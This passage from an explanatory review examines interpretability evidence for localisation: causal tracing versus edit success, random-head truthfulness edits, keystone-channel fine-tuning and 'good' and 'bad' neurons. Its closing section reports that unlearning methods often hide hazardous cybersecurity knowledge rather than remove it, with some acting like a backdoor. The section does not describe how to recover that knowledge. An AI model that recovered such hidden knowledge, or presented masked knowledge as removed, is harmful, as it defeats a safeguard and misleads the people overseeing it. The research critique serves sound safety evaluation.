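If tracing shows where to edit, edits at a layer should work best on the facts that tracing places there. Hase and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6, and correlations near zero at most other layers. They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain.

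| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures overstate the case a little. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves hardly any variation for tracing to predict. Layer choice probably explains so much mainly because edits at the last layer did worse.

But this ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the result held in settings with more variation. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods and four other goals.

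| Goal | Prompt | Desired change |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original test) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more probable |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noised subject | Make "Spain" more probable |

Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing, which copies the conditions of tracing almost exactly and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

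The result also held for a second model, a second dataset and a localisation method that zeroes a layer's representations instead of restoring them, so the problem extends to at least one form of ablation. But both models were small by current standards, and all the facts were short English statements.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Tracing measures where a model carries information about the existing answer. An edit has to raise the new answer's logit above the old one's, which it can do from many places in the residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 6 to the logit of "Spain", and an edit at layer 6 leads the model to add 10 to the logit of "Sweden". The model now answers "Sweden", although the edit hasn't changed the components that favour "Spain".

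Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that information about a fact builds up over several layers, and that an edit outside those layers can override it. They think many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. They acknowledge that this seems to conflict with evidence that swapping a transformer's layers can badly damage the model, which implies that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

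Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and on average across facts, ROME works better when it targets that token than when it targets others. This result supports the choice of token but doesn't identify the best layer for any particular fact.

### Random heads that work as well as located ones

The tracing study compared layers but didn't test whether a random set of components could do as well as a located one. Wang and Veitch (2025) ran that control on truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used 817 questions that invite common misconceptions and Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model with 1,024 attention heads.

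They began by repeating an earlier experiment. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell truthful from untruthful answers using the head's output, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They then shifted each of those heads' outputs by a fixed vector pointing from its average output for untruthful answers towards its average for truthful ones. The model's answers became more truthful while remaining informative. The same procedure on 16 random heads, repeated with 16 different sets, had a much smaller effect (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

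The comparison was unfair to the random heads. The vectors came from the same activations used to choose the 16 heads, so heads with inaccurate classifiers also got poor vectors. By the standards of most studies in this field, it would still count as a good result with a proper control.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each set of heads by training a small change to those heads alone, with an objective that favours truthful answers over untruthful ones. Editing the 16 located heads this way worked about as well as training a similar change across all the heads. Editing random heads, including the sets that had failed before, often worked just as well.

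They then trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. Five were as effective as the edit across all heads, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If that sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads could each control truthfulness on this test alone.

The 16 located heads may still matter. Training can create a new way of producing truthful answers instead of using the one the model already has, and the located heads kept a slight advantage when the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Ablating them would test more directly whether the model normally relies on them. The study also covers only one model and one behaviour. Truthfulness may be unusually easy to control from many places, since the model may already encode the right answer and need only a small change to output it. But the experiment shows that an edit can succeed completely at a location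 with no special connection to the behaviour.

### Training only a small set

Skills such as mathematics are harder to rewrite than single facts, so researchers usually change them by further training. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues used a method called grafting to find which parameters account for the effect of such training. They fine-tuned a model on a task, then copied the new values of some parameters into the original model. Copying a very small share of the parameters recovered most of the improvement.

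Grafting tests whether the grafted parameters are sufficient to reproduce what fine-tuning added. The original model may have used other parameters for the task, and training confined to a different small set might have worked equally well.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 10,000 mathematics problems, updating either all the weights or only those of the keystone channels. Removing these channels, 90 in the larger model and 42 in the smaller one, ruins every task. Each cell gives the model's score before fine-tuning, after full fine-tuning and after keystone-only fine-tuning, in that order.

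| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 49.6 / 31.4 / 51.2 | 23.6 / 25.0 / 29.8 |
| GSM8K | 83.4 / 70.1 / 84.3 | 29.3 / 45.0 / 50.3 |
| MMLU | 70.9 / 62.5 / 69.8 | 41.1 / 41.4 / 44.8 |
| Multilingual mathematics | 77.2 / 60.8 / 76.6 | 32.2 / 39.4 / 39.6 |
| Code | 53.2 / 32.2 / 55.0 | 24.6 / 33.1 / 33.9 |

Keystone-only training beat full fine-tuning on every test in the table. In the larger model, this was mostly because full fine-tuning made the model much worse. Keystone-only training improved on the original model by 1.6 points in competition mathematics, or 8 problems out of 500. Both methods used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have prevented the damage from full fine-tuning.

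The smaller model improved far more, by 21 points on GSM8K. But mathematics training also raised its score on code by 9 points and on MMLU by almost 4, so part of the improvement may be in following instructions or formatting answers as expected. In a separate experiment, keystone-only training also taught both models to recognise unsafe requests better than full fine-tuning did. The larger model's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.8% with keystone-only training and to 75.7% with full fine-tuning.

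Such a small set can have so much influence partly because the models are very sensitive to changes in it. When Ji and colleagues multiplied the keystone channels' outputs by a factor somewhat above or below 1 in two Qwen models, scores fell steeply. Rescaling the same number of random channels had much less effect.

They also report that keystone-only training changed the keystone weights by an average of only 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the larger model, over 5,000 times less than full fine-tuning did. They interpret this as a slight recalibration of the model. The figure is hard to believe as an average over the trained weights alone, because the training algorithm typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 400 times the reported average change over all of training. The average may include many weights that never moved.

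Ji and colleagues didn't compare their method with training random channels, which is the most important missing comparison. Given the truthfulness experiment, 90 random channels could plausibly have done nearly as well. They also didn't compare it with LoRA, which likewise trains few parameters and might also have avoided the harm from full fine-tuning.

Even if the keystone channels were the best ones to train, that would not show that mathematical ability is located in them, since training them also helped with a safety task. Training them may simply be a good way to adjust the whole model.

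### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Most searches look only for components that support a task. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, also look for components that get in its way. Their method, NeuronLLM, uses multiple-choice questions with four options and needs only five examples of a task:

1. Write three versions of each question with the options in a different order, so that a lucky preference for one letter counts for less.
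2. Use integrated gradients to score how much each MLP neuron raises the probability of the right option relative to the other three.
3. Discard neurons that rank among the most helpful on one example and the most harmful on another.
4. Add up the remaining scores and take the 100 highest ("good" neurons) and the 100 lowest ("bad" neurons).

Li and colleagues make a model worse by setting the activations of good neurons to zero and doubling those of bad ones, and make it better by doing the reverse. They always change 100 neurons in total, about 0.03% of those in Llama-2-7B. The accuracies below are for that model and are calculated from the relative changes they report.

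| Task | Intact | Made worse | Made better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying names | 60% | 28% | 75% |
| Identifying types of phrase | 43% | 28% | 46% |
| Judging sentiment | 56% | 19% | 70% |
| Common-sense questions | 56% | 28% | 61% |

Three of the four scores that fell are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have lost those skills, or it may no longer be able to match an answer to its letter, as seemed to happen when Bair and colleagues removed one head from a smaller Llama model. The improvements are more informative, because general damage would not normally raise a score.

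Another result favours the more general explanation for much of the damage. Some neurons were selected for several tasks. The table shows the average share of accuracy lost across the four tasks when Li and colleagues changed 100 of the neurons selected for each task, 100 of these shared neurons, 100 neurons chosen by a version of the knowledge-neuron method, or 100 random neurons.

| Model | Selected for the task | Shared | Knowledge-neuron method | Random |
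|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 38.5% | 12.8% | No loss |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 54.2% | 53.0% | 23.7% | No loss |
| Llama-2-13B | 33.0% | 14.5% | 5.4% | 0.4% |

In Baichuan, the shared neurons did almost as much damage as the neurons chosen for each task, but in the larger Llama model they did less than half as much. Once Li and colleagues excluded the shared neurons, the rest mainly affected the task they were chosen for. Li and colleagues also found that neurons that help with common-sense questions can hinder sentiment judgements, and vice versa, so a neuron is "good" or "bad" only relative to a task.

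Two controls strengthen this study: changing random neurons and changing the 100 most active neurons both had almost no effect. But both controls used the same simple change, zeroing or doubling. An optimised change to random neurons could have a much larger effect, as it did for random heads.

The evidence that using both kinds of neuron helps is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues tried 11 mixtures, from all good neurons to all bad ones, and reported the best, which can hardly do worse than either kind alone. In Llama-2-7B, changing only good neurons reduced accuracy by 42.1%, changing only bad ones by 44.6%, and changing the best mixture by 51.4%. Each task also had only 100 test questions, and the models date from 2023.

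### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, usually because that knowledge is dangerous, while keeping the rest. Developers often judge it by whether the model's score on questions about the subject falls to the level of guessing. Researchers use much the same reasoning in ablation studies when they treat a fall in accuracy as the loss of an ability.

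At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested that reasoning on publicly available models that had been through unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives some of the figures. The test used the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 questions. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

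Even a model with no knowledge of the subject can assign the right answer a higher probability because of its wording, so the fair baseline may be somewhat above 25%. Nine models did not pass this test, though failing it doesn't prove that their knowledge is gone. But for the 14 that passed, the low letter scores clearly understated what the models could still recognise.

Wen and colleagues found the reverse in pruned models, which could often choose the right answer from a list but could no longer write it. In both cases the score depended on how the model had to respond. A low score can mean that information is missing, that it no longer reaches the output, or that something else now interferes with it. Shone and Dunlap found signs of interference. Some methods seem to work like a backdoor, in which text about the subject triggers a change in the model's behaviour. Li and Janson's distinction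 between deletion and spoofing applies here too, except that training has built the misleading signal into the weights.

Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons are involved in a typical fact, which makes it less surprising that unlearning so often leaves knowledge behind. A method can lower a test score by changing the model's last steps before the answer, which is easier than finding every component that contributes to the fact.

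Hidden knowledge may still be harder to misuse than knowledge that is easy to elicit, so these methods can have some value as safeguards. Researchers who want to argue that an ablation has removed an ability need to ask the same questions in several ways and find that the model fails every version. Even then, the knowledge could remain in a form that the tests can't detect.
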